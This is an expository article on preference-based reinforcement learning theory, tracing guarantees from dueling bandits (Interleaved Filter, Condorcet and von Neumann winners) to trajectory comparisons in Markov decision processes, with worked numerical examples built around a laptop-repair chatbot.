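# Preference-based learning theory from bandits to general Markov decision processes

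## Background on comparisons, bandits and Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Somebody has to specify those rewards, and for many tasks, such as helping in a household or holding a useful conversation, nobody knows how to do it well. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the numbers with comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit large language models to human judgements. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011. They note that many writers use "preference-based reinforcement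 learning" and "RLHF" interchangeably, though RLHF now also includes other feedback, such as corrections and numerical ratings.

Preference-based learning theory concerns how many trials and human judgements a learner needs to behave close to optimally. The number depends heavily on whether each decision stands alone or belongs to a longer sequence. Even for ordinary numerical rewards, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe the worst-case theory of single decisions as essentially complete and the theory of long sequences as the current frontier.

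### A conversation of three turns

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that their laptop will not start, and the chatbot has three replies in which to help. Each reply can propose a repair or ask a question, and what the person writes next depends on it. For example, the person will describe the warning light if asked about it, but a wrong guess uses up a turn and leads to another complaint. A labeller then reads two such conversations that begin with the same complaint and marks the one that went better, but nobody scores the individual replies.

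In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) treat the dialogue so far as the state and the chatbot's next reply as the action. The user's answer completes the next state. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks the necessary information may do better to ask for it. The paper uses judgements of whole conversations because a labeller who sees only that turn can hardly tell which case this is.

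### From bandits to Markov decision processes

The simplest model has no conversation in it at all. In a *multi-armed bandit*, the learner picks one of $A$ actions in each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ and observes a noisy reward with unknown mean $f(a_t)$. Then the round is over, and the choice has no effect on later rounds. A *contextual bandit* adds a context $x$, such as a user's question, which the learner sees before acting and cannot influence. The mean reward is now $f(x,a)$ and the aim is a rule $\pi$ from contexts to actions that achieves

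$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

A chatbot that gives one reply to each of many unrelated questions fits this description. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods treat language models this way. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two actions in each round and sees only which one won.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a sequence of decisions in which each action can affect the states that follow. It has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in one episode. An episode begins in a random state $s_1$. At step $h$ the learner takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$, and the process moves to state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h,a_h)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Dialogue satisfies this condition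 trivially because the state contains everything written so far, but this makes the number of states enormous. An MDP is *tabular* if it is small enough for a table with one row per state, and most of the early theorems concern that case.

The modeller also chooses the size of a step. Lang and colleagues note that even a single reply becomes an MDP if each action is one token (a word or piece of a word) and the next state is the previous text plus that token.

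Five further notions recur throughout the theory.

- A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.
- A *trajectory* is the record of one episode, $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$.
- The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $R(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)$. A policy's expected return is $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]$, and the best policy $\pi^\star$ maximizes it.
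- The *value function* is the return that a policy can still expect from a given state onwards, $V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{k=h}^{H} r_k(s_k,a_k) \mid s_h=s\big]$.
- The *Bellman equation* ties the best achievable value at one step to the best achievable value at the next, with $V^\star_{H+1}=0$:

$$V_h^\star(s)=\max_a\Big\{ r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\star(s')\Big\}.$$

Anyone who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can solve this equation backwards from the last step. For example, with invented numbers for the first turn of the laptop conversation, a guessed repair earns 0.3 at once and leaves the chatbot in a state worth 0.2, for a total of 0.5. A question earns nothing at once. It has a 0.8 probability of bringing a useful description, after which the remaining two turns are worth 0.9, and a 0.2 probability of bringing a vague one, after which they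 are worth 0.4. Asking is therefore worth $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.8$, so the chatbot should ask. A learner that treated the turn as a bandit would compare only the immediate rewards, 0.3 and 0, and guess a repair.

An MDP with $H=1$ is a contextual bandit, and if it also has only one state, it is a plain bandit. Every guarantee for MDPs therefore includes one for bandits as a special case, but extending bandit guarantees to MDPs is difficult.

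### The comparison protocol

In preference-based learning the rewards exist, or the theory supposes that they do, but the learner never sees them. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use what has become the standard protocol. In each round $t$:

1. the learner chooses two policies, $\pi_t^1$ and $\pi_t^2$;
2. it runs each for one episode and records the trajectories $\tau_t^1$ and $\tau_t^2$;
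3. it receives one binary label $o_t$, equal to 1 if the labeller prefers $\tau_t^1$ and 0 if the labeller prefers $\tau_t^2$.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also requires the learner to submit only trajectories it has generated. The learner cannot construct an artificial pair to resolve a specific uncertainty, because people may be unable to judge artificial examples, such as images of random pixels.

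Labellers are inconsistent, so the theory needs a model of how returns produce labels. Most papers use the *Bradley–Terry–Luce model*,

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}},$$

where $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means that the labeller prefers $\tau_1$. If one conversation has a return of 2 and the other a return of 1, the probability that the labeller prefers the better one is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. In about 27 of a hundred such pairs the label is "wrong". A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95, and equal returns make the label a fair coin toss. Adding 5 to both returns changes nothing, and so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level.

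The logistic curve is only one choice. The general form is

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),$$

where the *link function* $\sigma$ is increasing and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. What most analyses require of it is a positive *slope constant* $\alpha$, the smallest value of the derivative $\sigma'(x)$ over all differences $x$ that can occur. Suppose the learner has estimated a preference probability to within 0.01. Inverting the link gives an estimate of the difference in return to within $0.01/\alpha$. For the logistic link and differences between $-1$ and 1, $\alpha$ is about 0.197 and the error is at most about 0.05; since the curve flattens at large differences, a wider range of returns means a smaller $\alpha$ and a larger error. Some papers, that of Pacchiano and colleagues among them, write $\kappa$ for the inverse, $1/\alpha$.

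### How to read a guarantee

Theorems in this field come in two main forms. One of them bounds the *regret*, the total shortfall against the best policy while learning is going on. For compared trajectories, Pacchiano and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\pi^\star)-\tfrac12\big(J(\pi_t^1)+J(\pi_t^2)\big)\Big).$$

Both policies count toward regret because the learner has to run both. If it compares a good policy with a deliberately bad one to get an informative label, the bad policy adds to its regret. The definition of regret uses the hidden returns, so the learner cannot compute its own regret, although a mathematical analysis can bound it.

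If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner's average loss per round never shrinks. The usual goal is growth like $\sqrt{T}$. For the plain bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of order $\sqrt{AT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and show that no algorithm can do better on every instance. Take $A=10$ and ignore constants and logarithms. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 316, or 0.032 per round. After a million rounds it is about 3,162, or 0.0032 per round, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces the average loss tenfold. After five rounds the bound is about 7, which is uninformative because regret over five rounds cannot exceed 5.

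Such a bound usually holds with high probability, written $1-\delta$, because an unlucky run of observations can mislead any learner. It also usually covers the worst case among all problems that satisfy the assumptions, so typical performance may be much better. The notation $\widetilde{O}(\cdot)$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

The other form of theorem bounds how much data the learner needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Preference-based learning requires two counts, which Wang and colleagues call the *sample complexity* (the number of interactions with the environment) and the *query complexity* (the number of calls on human evaluators). The two can differ greatly, because a learner may run many episodes and ask about few of them. A simulated episode may cost a fraction of a cent, whereas a person needs time to read two long conversations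 carefully.

A regret bound gives a sample bound with little extra work. The standard method, described in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020), is to run the algorithm for $T$ episodes and then output one of the policies it used, chosen at random. The expected shortfall of this policy is the algorithm's average regret. In the bandit example, the average falls to $\varepsilon$ after roughly $A/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is 100,000 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$. There is no equally good conversion from a sample bound to a regret bound, because a learner can perform terribly during its search and still find an excellent policy at the end.

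### Rewards on two different scales

The powers of $H$ in two bounds can be compared directly only if the returns are on the same scale. Wang and colleagues let each step's reward go up to 1, so the return can reach $H$. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) bounds the whole return by 1. With $H=10$, an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ is one per cent of the possible range on the first scale and ten per cent on the second. To convert from returns of at most $H$ to returns of at most 1, one divides a regret bound by $H$ and replaces $\varepsilon$ by $H\varepsilon$ in a sample bound, so a requirement of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes becomes $H/\varepsilon^2$.

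Rescaling turns a theorem for per-step rewards of at most 1 into a theorem for per-step rewards of at most $1/H$, which is a narrower class than all rewards with a total of at most 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes the two assumptions and uses sparse rewards to show the difference. If the laptop conversation earns its entire reward of 1 when the machine finally starts, it satisfies the bound on the total but violates the bound of $1/3$ on each step. An old algorithm can still handle such cases, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that the simple conversion multiplies the regret by a further factor of $H$, or the number of episodes by $H^2$. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also warns of extra powers of $H$.

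With comparison feedback, if one divides all returns by $H$ and the labeller's behaviour stays the same, the link must change from $\sigma(x)$ to $\sigma(Hx)$, and the slope constant from $\alpha$ to $H\alpha$. Keeping the plain logistic link while capping returns at 1 means assuming a very noisy labeller, who prefers the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73 per cent of the time.

The common scale made it possible to ask whether long episodes are inherently harder. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $H$, even with the total reward capped at 1. The conjecture was false. For numerical rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAT}+S^2A$, in which $H$ enters only through logarithms, and $\sqrt{SAT}$ is also the best possible rate for contextual bandits. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement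 Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the logarithms too and obtains $\sqrt{SAT}+S^8A^3$. Both results require transition probabilities that are the same at every step. If these can vary, an extra factor of about $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable.

The lower-order terms in the two bounds also matter. With 10 states and 5 actions, $S^2A$ is 500 and $S^8A^3$ is 12.5 billion. Until $T$ exceeds 12.5 billion, the newer bound is larger than the worst possible regret, so its advantage is only theoretical for now.

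Zhou and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, on the ground that learning it is not a main obstacle in reinforcement learning. This is reasonable when the learner observes a numerical reward after every action, but much less so when a preference-based learner gets only one bit of feedback for two whole episodes.

### How a Markov decision process differs from a bandit

An action in a bandit can be judged by its immediate result, but an action in an MDP also affects which states come next, so its value depends on what the learner will do in those states. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks bad on its own but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. The policy the learner is trying to improve also determines what it can learn about the alternatives. For example, a chatbot that always guesses instead of asking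 never sees how users respond to questions.

Labels are also much coarser than the behaviour being compared. Two options at each turn give 8 possible sequences of choices over three turns and more than a million over twenty, but each comparison still returns a single bit. If a laptop conversation loses, the fault may lie in the first reply or the last, or the other conversation may have won through luck with its user. Working out which choices were responsible is the *credit assignment* problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish *process rewards*, one number for each step, from an *outcome label*, one number for the whole trajectory. Foster and Rakhlin explain that process rewards help so much because they let the learner break the choice of a policy into single-step choices, as the Bellman equation does. A preference label gives less information than an outcome label, since it only compares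 one return with another.

Labellers could instead compare single replies, so that the labels match the decisions. But they could then make the error that Lang and colleagues describe, in which a labeller marks down a good question because its benefit has not yet appeared. For tasks where later steps can reverse how earlier ones are judged, finer labels may be wrong more often.

The remaining difference concerns exploration. Even in a bandit, the learner must explore deliberately. Foster and Rakhlin consider one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each action once and then keeps choosing whichever did better will, with probability 0.25, never return to the better action. Occasional random choices prevent this, but learning is slower, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

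Random exploration can fail completely in an MDP, because the informative states may lie at the end of a long chain of correct actions. In Foster and Rakhlin's "combination lock" example, one action at each of $H$ steps moves the learner forward and the other rules out any reward, which comes only after $H$ correct actions. A learner that acts at random succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$. For a similar puzzle with 50 steps, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an expected wait of $2^{50}$ episodes, or about $10^{15}$. A learner that remembers which action advanced it from each position, and always heads for the furthest point it has reached, needs 25.5 episodes on average. That rule works only for this puzzle. Foster and Rakhlin obtain the general version from *optimism*, where the learner acts as if anything it has not yet tried were as good as the data permit.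 This reduces the number of episodes needed from exponential to polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$.

Those results assume that the learner sees its rewards. In the combination lock, every failed attempt has a return of zero. If a labeller compares two failed attempts, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model makes either preference equally likely, so these labels contain no information about where the reward is, however many the learner collects. The learner still sees the states it passes through, and it has to use them to reach new parts of the environment before human comparisons can help.

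## Up to 2019: guarantees for one decision at a time

The first guarantees for learning from comparisons came from web search, which has none of the exploration problems of the combination lock. A search engine answers a query, the user clicks on a result, and the next query comes from somebody else. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted an engine to improve its ranking function from these clicks alone. Clicks make poor numerical scores because users tend to click on higher results whether or not they are relevant. Comparisons are more reliable, so the engine merges the rankings of two functions into one list, and the clicks indicate which function the user prefers.

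Since nobody observes the user's satisfaction, Yue and Joachims measured regret in win probabilities. For each of the two functions chosen in a round, they took the probability that the best function would beat it, subtracted one half, and added the difference to the regret. Comparing the best function with itself adds no regret, but it also yields no information.

Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps one setting of the ranking function's parameters, compares it with a nearby setting in a random direction, and takes a small step in that direction if the nearby setting wins. The expected regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ if the link is smooth and the hidden value of a setting is a strictly concave function of the parameters, so that it has a single peak. At that rate, reducing average regret tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at the $\sqrt{T}$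 rate.

### Interleaved Filter, step by step

Regret can grow far more slowly when the learner chooses from a short list. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, took $K$ options and wrote the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ as $\tfrac12+\Delta_{ij}$. They assumed that the options have a true order from best to worst and that, whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$,

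$$\max(\Delta_{ij},\Delta_{jk}) \;\le\; \Delta_{ik} \;\le\; \Delta_{ij}+\Delta_{jk}.$$

The left-hand inequality is called *strong stochastic transitivity*, and the right-hand one is called the *stochastic triangle inequality*. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model satisfies both. For example, if three options have hidden values of 2, 1 and 0, each neighbouring pair has a margin of 0.23. The outer pair has a margin of 0.38, which lies between 0.23 and the sum of the two neighbouring margins, 0.46.

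The better of the paper's two algorithms, Interleaved Filter 2, works as follows.

1. It picks a random option as the candidate and puts all others on a waiting list.
2. It duels the candidate once against every option on the list, then goes round again. For each opponent it records the candidate's share of wins $\hat p$ after $n$ duels and the interval $\hat p \pm \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, with $\delta = 1/(TK^2)$.
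3. If an interval lies entirely above one half, that opponent leaves the list.
4. If an interval lies entirely below one half, the candidate drops out and the opponent replaces it. Every option that was trailing the old candidate leaves as well, even if the evidence against it is still weak, and all counts restart from zero.
5. Once the list is empty, the surviving candidate duels itself for the remaining rounds.

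With $K=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 13.8. Suppose the candidate is already the best option. An opponent that loses 90 per cent of its duels leaves after about 86 of them, at a total regret of about 35. One that loses 60 per cent stays for about 1,380 duels and costs about 138. The number of duels grows like $1/\Delta^2$ while each costs only $\Delta$, so an opponent costs about $1/\Delta$ in all. The extra removals in step 4 keep the expected number of pairings proportional to $K$. The algorithm returns the wrong option with probability at most $1/T$, which adds only a constant to the expected regret. Together these facts give

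$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)] = O\!\left(\frac{K}{\Delta_{\min}}\log T\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the margin between the best option and the second best. If this is 0.1, the bound without its constant is 921 after 10,000 rounds and only 1,382 after a million. If it is 0.001, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 92,000, more than the largest regret possible.

An ordinary knockout tournament would do much worse than Interleaved Filter. It can pair two poor options that are nearly equal. Separating them takes a great many duels, and each duel adds a lot of regret because both options are poor. Interleaved Filter avoids this by comparing all the other options with one candidate and quickly dropping the weak ones.

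Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor across all such problems. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives a sharper requirement. To rule out option $i$ through its losses to $j$, a learner needs about $\log T/d(p,\tfrac12)$ duels between them, where $p$ is the probability that $i$ wins and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two probabilities can be distinguished from data. For $p=0.4$ and $T=10{,}000$, this is about 460 duels, a third of what Interleaved Filter would use.

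Later work mostly weakened the assumptions. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes Beat the Mean, which allows transitivity to fail by a factor $\gamma$ but has a factor of $\gamma^7$ in its regret bound, or 128 for $\gamma=2$. Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) assumes no order among the options, only that one of them beats all the others. Its bound is of order $K^2+K\log T$, and unlike Interleaved Filter, it does not require $T$ in advance.

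### Preferences that form a cycle

An option that beats every other option with probability above one half is a *Condorcet winner*. If each option has a hidden value and the higher-valued option in any pair wins more often, the option with the highest value is the Condorcet winner. A population of users may not fit this model, even if each user's preferences are consistent.

Suppose a chatbot can open the laptop conversation by proposing a repair, asking a question or linking to the manual. Forty per cent of its users rank these replies repair, question, manual; another 40 per cent rank them manual, repair, question; and the remaining 20 per cent rank them question, manual, repair. The table gives the probability that the reply in each row beats the reply in each column.

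| Reply | Repair | Question | Manual | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Question | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Manual | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Repair beats question, question beats manual and manual beats repair, so there is no Condorcet winner. The *Borda winner* is the reply with the highest chance of beating another reply chosen at random. Here the Borda winner is repair, although 60 per cent of users prefer manual to repair.

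Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed to let the learner randomize. A *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities $w$ such that

$$\sum_a w(a)\Pr(a \succ b)\ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every option } b.$$

In the example, the chatbot would link to the manual 60 per cent of the time and use each of the other replies 20 per cent of the time. This mixture wins exactly half its duels against any of the three. Such a mixture always exists because the duel is a zero-sum game in which both players have the same options, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees each player a strategy that at least breaks even. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner.

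Another defect of the Borda winner is that it can change when near-copies of an option are added. Dudík and colleagues stress this because large sets of policies contain many near-duplicates. If we add three rewordings of the manual reply to the example, question has a Borda score of 0.52 and repair has 0.48, so question becomes the Borda winner, although 80 per cent of users prefer repair to it. The *Copeland winner*, the option that beats the most others, switches to question after a single rewording is added. The von Neumann winner changes only by dividing the manual's 60 per cent among the copies.

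Dudík and colleagues tested how often this matters by sampling sets of ranking functions from a Microsoft web-search collection and simulating users looking for general information. The chance that a set had a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the set grew, but the different definitions of a winner seldom gave very different results. In more than 99.9 per cent of cases, the von Neumann winner gave some weight to a Copeland winner, and in over a million samples it never gave weight to more than five functions.

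Most algorithms of the period nevertheless aimed at a single winner. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), which introduced RUCB, treats the Borda winner as an arm a learner might choose by mistake. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues obtained regret of order $K\log T$ against the Copeland winner, which always exists. The von Neumann winner became important again when researchers doubted that a single reward function could explain human preferences. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still uses a regularized version of it as its target.

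### Turning duels into numerical rewards

A learner can find the Borda winner with any ordinary bandit algorithm. Each time the algorithm chooses an option, the learner duels it against a random opponent and counts a win as a reward of 1. An option's average reward is then its Borda score. This works for identifying the Borda winner, but the random opponents add regret for as long as the method runs.

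Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, looked for a conversion that also keeps regret low. They gave each option a hidden average value between 0 and 1 and assumed a linear link, so an option worth $u$ beats one worth $v$ with probability $(1+u-v)/2$. Against an opponent worth 0.5, an option worth 0.8 wins 65 per cent of the time and an option worth 0.2 wins 35 per cent. If the opponent is fixed or drawn from a fixed distribution, wins and losses therefore act as numerical rewards whose averages rank the options correctly. But the opponent must improve too, or its regret keeps growing.

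Ailon and colleagues' first solution, Doubler, divides time into periods of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. Within a period, one side of the duel draws its options from a fixed list while a bandit algorithm chooses for the other side. Those choices become the fixed list for the next period. If the bandit algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, Doubler increases it by a constant factor; if its regret is logarithmic, Doubler adds another factor of $\log T$. Doubler also handles infinite sets of options whose values are linear in known features.

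MultiSBM, which handles finite lists of options, avoids the extra logarithm. It keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each possible opponent, and the option chosen in one round becomes the opponent in the next. As the best option becomes the opponent more often, the bandit algorithm for that opponent gets more data and chooses better, so the best option is chosen even more often.

The simplest method, Sparring, runs two bandit algorithms against each other and rewards the winner. In simulations with six options, averaged over 400 runs for each of 16 scenarios, it had the lowest regret throughout, including with nonlinear link functions. Ailon and colleagues conjectured a regret bound for it in this setting but could not prove one, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing.

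They also noted a conversion in the other direction, which turns any dueling algorithm into an ordinary bandit algorithm with at most twice the regret. Dueling therefore cannot be fundamentally easier than learning from numerical rewards. For single decisions with a known linear link, replacing rewards with comparisons makes learning only slightly harder. The linear link is a favourable case because its slope constant $\alpha$ is $\tfrac12$ over the whole range, whereas the logistic curve flattens.

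### Contexts and large sets of rules

The best search ranking depends on who is searching. Dudík and colleagues therefore added contexts to the duels and had the learner, choosing among $K$ actions, compete with the best policy in a set $\Pi$. The probability that one policy beats another is the probability that its action beats the other's, averaged over random contexts.

A dueling algorithm with policies as its options would have regret at least proportional to the size of $\Pi$. Dudík and colleagues instead ran two copies of Exp4.P, a contextual bandit algorithm, against each other and proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is

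$$O\big(\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}\big).$$

The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, because one duel between two actions is evidence about every policy that would have chosen either action in that context. It holds even if an adversary picks the contexts and preferences. However, the bound is relative to the best policy in $\Pi$, and the algorithm must still store and update a weight for every policy.

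To avoid those weights, the same paper assumes an *oracle*, a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest total loss on a given dataset. Ordinary classification software can approximate one. The learner first duels random pairs of actions, then uses the oracle to compute an approximate von Neumann winner. Regret grows faster with $T$ under this method, on the order of $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ times the cube root of $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$.

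### Every policy as an arm

These proofs depend on simple feedback. Interleaved Filter can repeat any duel, and its confidence intervals shrink because the win probability stays the same. The learner's choice does not affect the next round. The set of options is also either small or structured so that one duel informs the learner about many options, as with linear values or a shared set of actions.

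The obvious way to apply this theory to a Markov decision process is to treat each policy as an arm. If each pair of episodes receives one label, as is usual, this is formally a dueling bandit, because the learner can run the same two policies again, the probability that one beats the other is constant, and each episode starts afresh. If these probabilities have the required order, the theorem for Interleaved Filter applies unchanged.

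Treating each policy as an arm creates too many arms. A deterministic policy picks one of $A$ actions for each of $S$ states at each of $H$ steps, so there are $A^{SH}$ of them. With 2 actions, 5 states and 10 steps, this is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Interleaved Filter begins by dueling its candidate once against every other arm. At one comparison per second, this first pass would take about 36 million years. The $K^2$ in the bound for RUCB would be about $10^{30}$.

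Yet the environment has only 100 combinations of state, action and step, each with one reward and one distribution over next states. Two policies that differ in one state at one step share 49 of their 50 choices, but an algorithm that treats them as separate arms learns nothing about one from the other.

Dudík and colleagues' bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, and $\ln 2^{50}$ is only about 35. Even setting aside the memory, about nine petabytes at eight bytes per weight, the number of actions is still an obstacle. Their method of reusing random duels needs data in which the actions taken agree with the policies under evaluation. In a contextual bandit with two actions, a random choice agrees with a given policy half the time. Over ten steps it agrees throughout with probability $2^{-10}$, and both trajectories agree with their respective policies with probability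 $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The data requirement therefore grows exponentially with the horizon.

A useful theory for MDPs therefore has to learn about individual states and actions, even though each label covers two whole episodes.

### Sequential methods without guarantees

People who built robots and game-playing programs were using preferences before such a theory existed. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) worked on swarm robotics, where an expert can neither write down a reward function nor demonstrate the desired behaviour but can often say which of two attempts is better. In the approach they built on, the robot demonstrates a new policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the program uses the rankings to estimate the value of further policies.

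A more general framework, also from 2012, used preferences between trajectories and allowed some pairs to be incomparable. It was meant to avoid numerical rewards, which are often arbitrary. One study of medical treatment, for example, had assigned −60 to the death of a patient. The algorithm tried each action in a sampled state, followed the current policy to the end of the episode, and trained a model to rank the actions by their outcomes. Two case studies showed that it could work, but there was no proof of how many episodes it would need.

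By 2014, an evolutionary method could generate candidate policies and compare sample trajectories from them until it identified the best candidates with high probability. This guarantee applied to a given list of candidates, so it was a bandit guarantee with policies as arms. It did not bound the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the MDP.

In the best-known demonstration, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks in 2017 to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared video clips a second or two long, a network learned a reward function that explained their choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximized it. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

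Practitioners could move ahead of theorists because their task was easier. An engineer can watch whether the robot does a backflip and start again if it fails, whereas a theorem must cover every environment that meets its assumptions, including combination locks. Short clips reduce the credit assignment problem, and neural networks apply what they learn in one state to similar states, though nobody could say in general how well. Practitioners could also feed a learned reward into existing software without knowing how its errors would affect the final policy. A regret bound has to account for those errors along with exploration and noisy labels, and the theory of exploration was unfinished even for numerical rewards. The 2018 conjecture about long horizons was not refuted until 2020. Dueling Posterior Sampling, published that same year, gave the first regret analysis for learning from trajectory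 comparisons.

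## 2020–2023: what comparing trajectories leaves undetermined

Treating every policy of a Markov decision process as an arm has a second problem besides the number of arms. Unlike an option with a fixed hidden value, a policy can have a different return in every episode, so it can win most of its comparisons with another policy and still have a lower expected return.

### Win rate and expected return

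Suppose a safe policy always returns 1, while a risky policy returns 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The risky policy is the better choice because its expected return is 1.2. Yet a labeller who always picks the trajectory with the higher return will prefer the safe policy in 60 per cent of comparisons. The labels record which trajectory had the higher return, but not that the risky policy wins by 2 and loses by 1.

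With a noisy labeller, the result depends on the link. If the link is logistic with scale $c$, so that a difference $x$ in return gives a win probability of $\sigma(cx)$, then

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \succ \text{risky}) = 0.6\,\sigma(c)+0.4\,\sigma(-2c).$$

At $c=1$ this is 0.486, so the labeller slightly favours the risky policy, which has the higher expected return. At $c=3$ it is 0.573, and the labeller favours the safe one. The change comes at about $c=1.32$. The more accurate labeller gives the worse ranking because the logistic curve flattens away from zero. Near zero the curve is almost straight, so a win by 2 shifts the probability nearly twice as far as a win by 1. At $c=3$ both margins are close to certain wins and count almost equally. A linear link would always rank policies by expected return, since averaging a linear function gives the same result as applying it to the average. With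 $\sigma(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{x}{4}$, for example, the safe policy wins 45 per cent of the time.

The win rate misleads only a learner that relies on it alone. At $c=3$, a learner that knows the link can examine the outcomes separately. The safe trajectory beats a return of 0 in 95.3 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of 1, and loses to a return of 3 in 99.8 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of 2. Weighting these differences by how often each outcome occurs gives $0.4\times2-0.6\times1=0.2$ in favour of the risky policy. The calculation also requires the link to have enough slope to be inverted.

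### Three policies in a cycle

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that there may be no policy that beats all the others when comparisons are noise-free. Their example has six states and two steps. The first action earns no reward and leads, partly by chance, to one of five final states. The final state's reward is the whole return, so a policy is a choice of first action.

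| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Comparison it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 1 (probability 0.2) or 0.01 (0.8) | 0.208 | to $\pi_1$, 80% of the time |
| $\pi_1$ | always 0.02 | 0.02 | to $\pi_2$, 60% of the time |
| $\pi_2$ | 0.5 (probability 0.6) or 0 (0.4) | 0.30 | to $\pi_0$, 52% of the time |

Policy $\pi_0$ beats $\pi_2$ with probability $0.2+0.32=0.52$. It wins whenever it earns 1, which has probability 0.2, and also when it earns 0.01 while $\pi_2$ earns nothing, which has probability $0.8\times0.4=0.32$.

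The cycle among the chatbot's three replies arose because users ranked them differently. Here a single labeller ranks all trajectories consistently and never errs. Policy $\pi_2$ has the highest expected return, but comparisons between policies do not single it out. The von Neumann winner does not single it out either. It plays the three policies with probabilities of about 0.24, 0.05 and 0.71, and its expected return is only 0.26.

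Noise in the labels would remove the cycle. These returns are so close together that the plain logistic link is nearly linear over their differences, and a labeller who follows it prefers $\pi_2$ to $\pi_0$ with probability 0.524 and to $\pi_1$ with probability 0.569.

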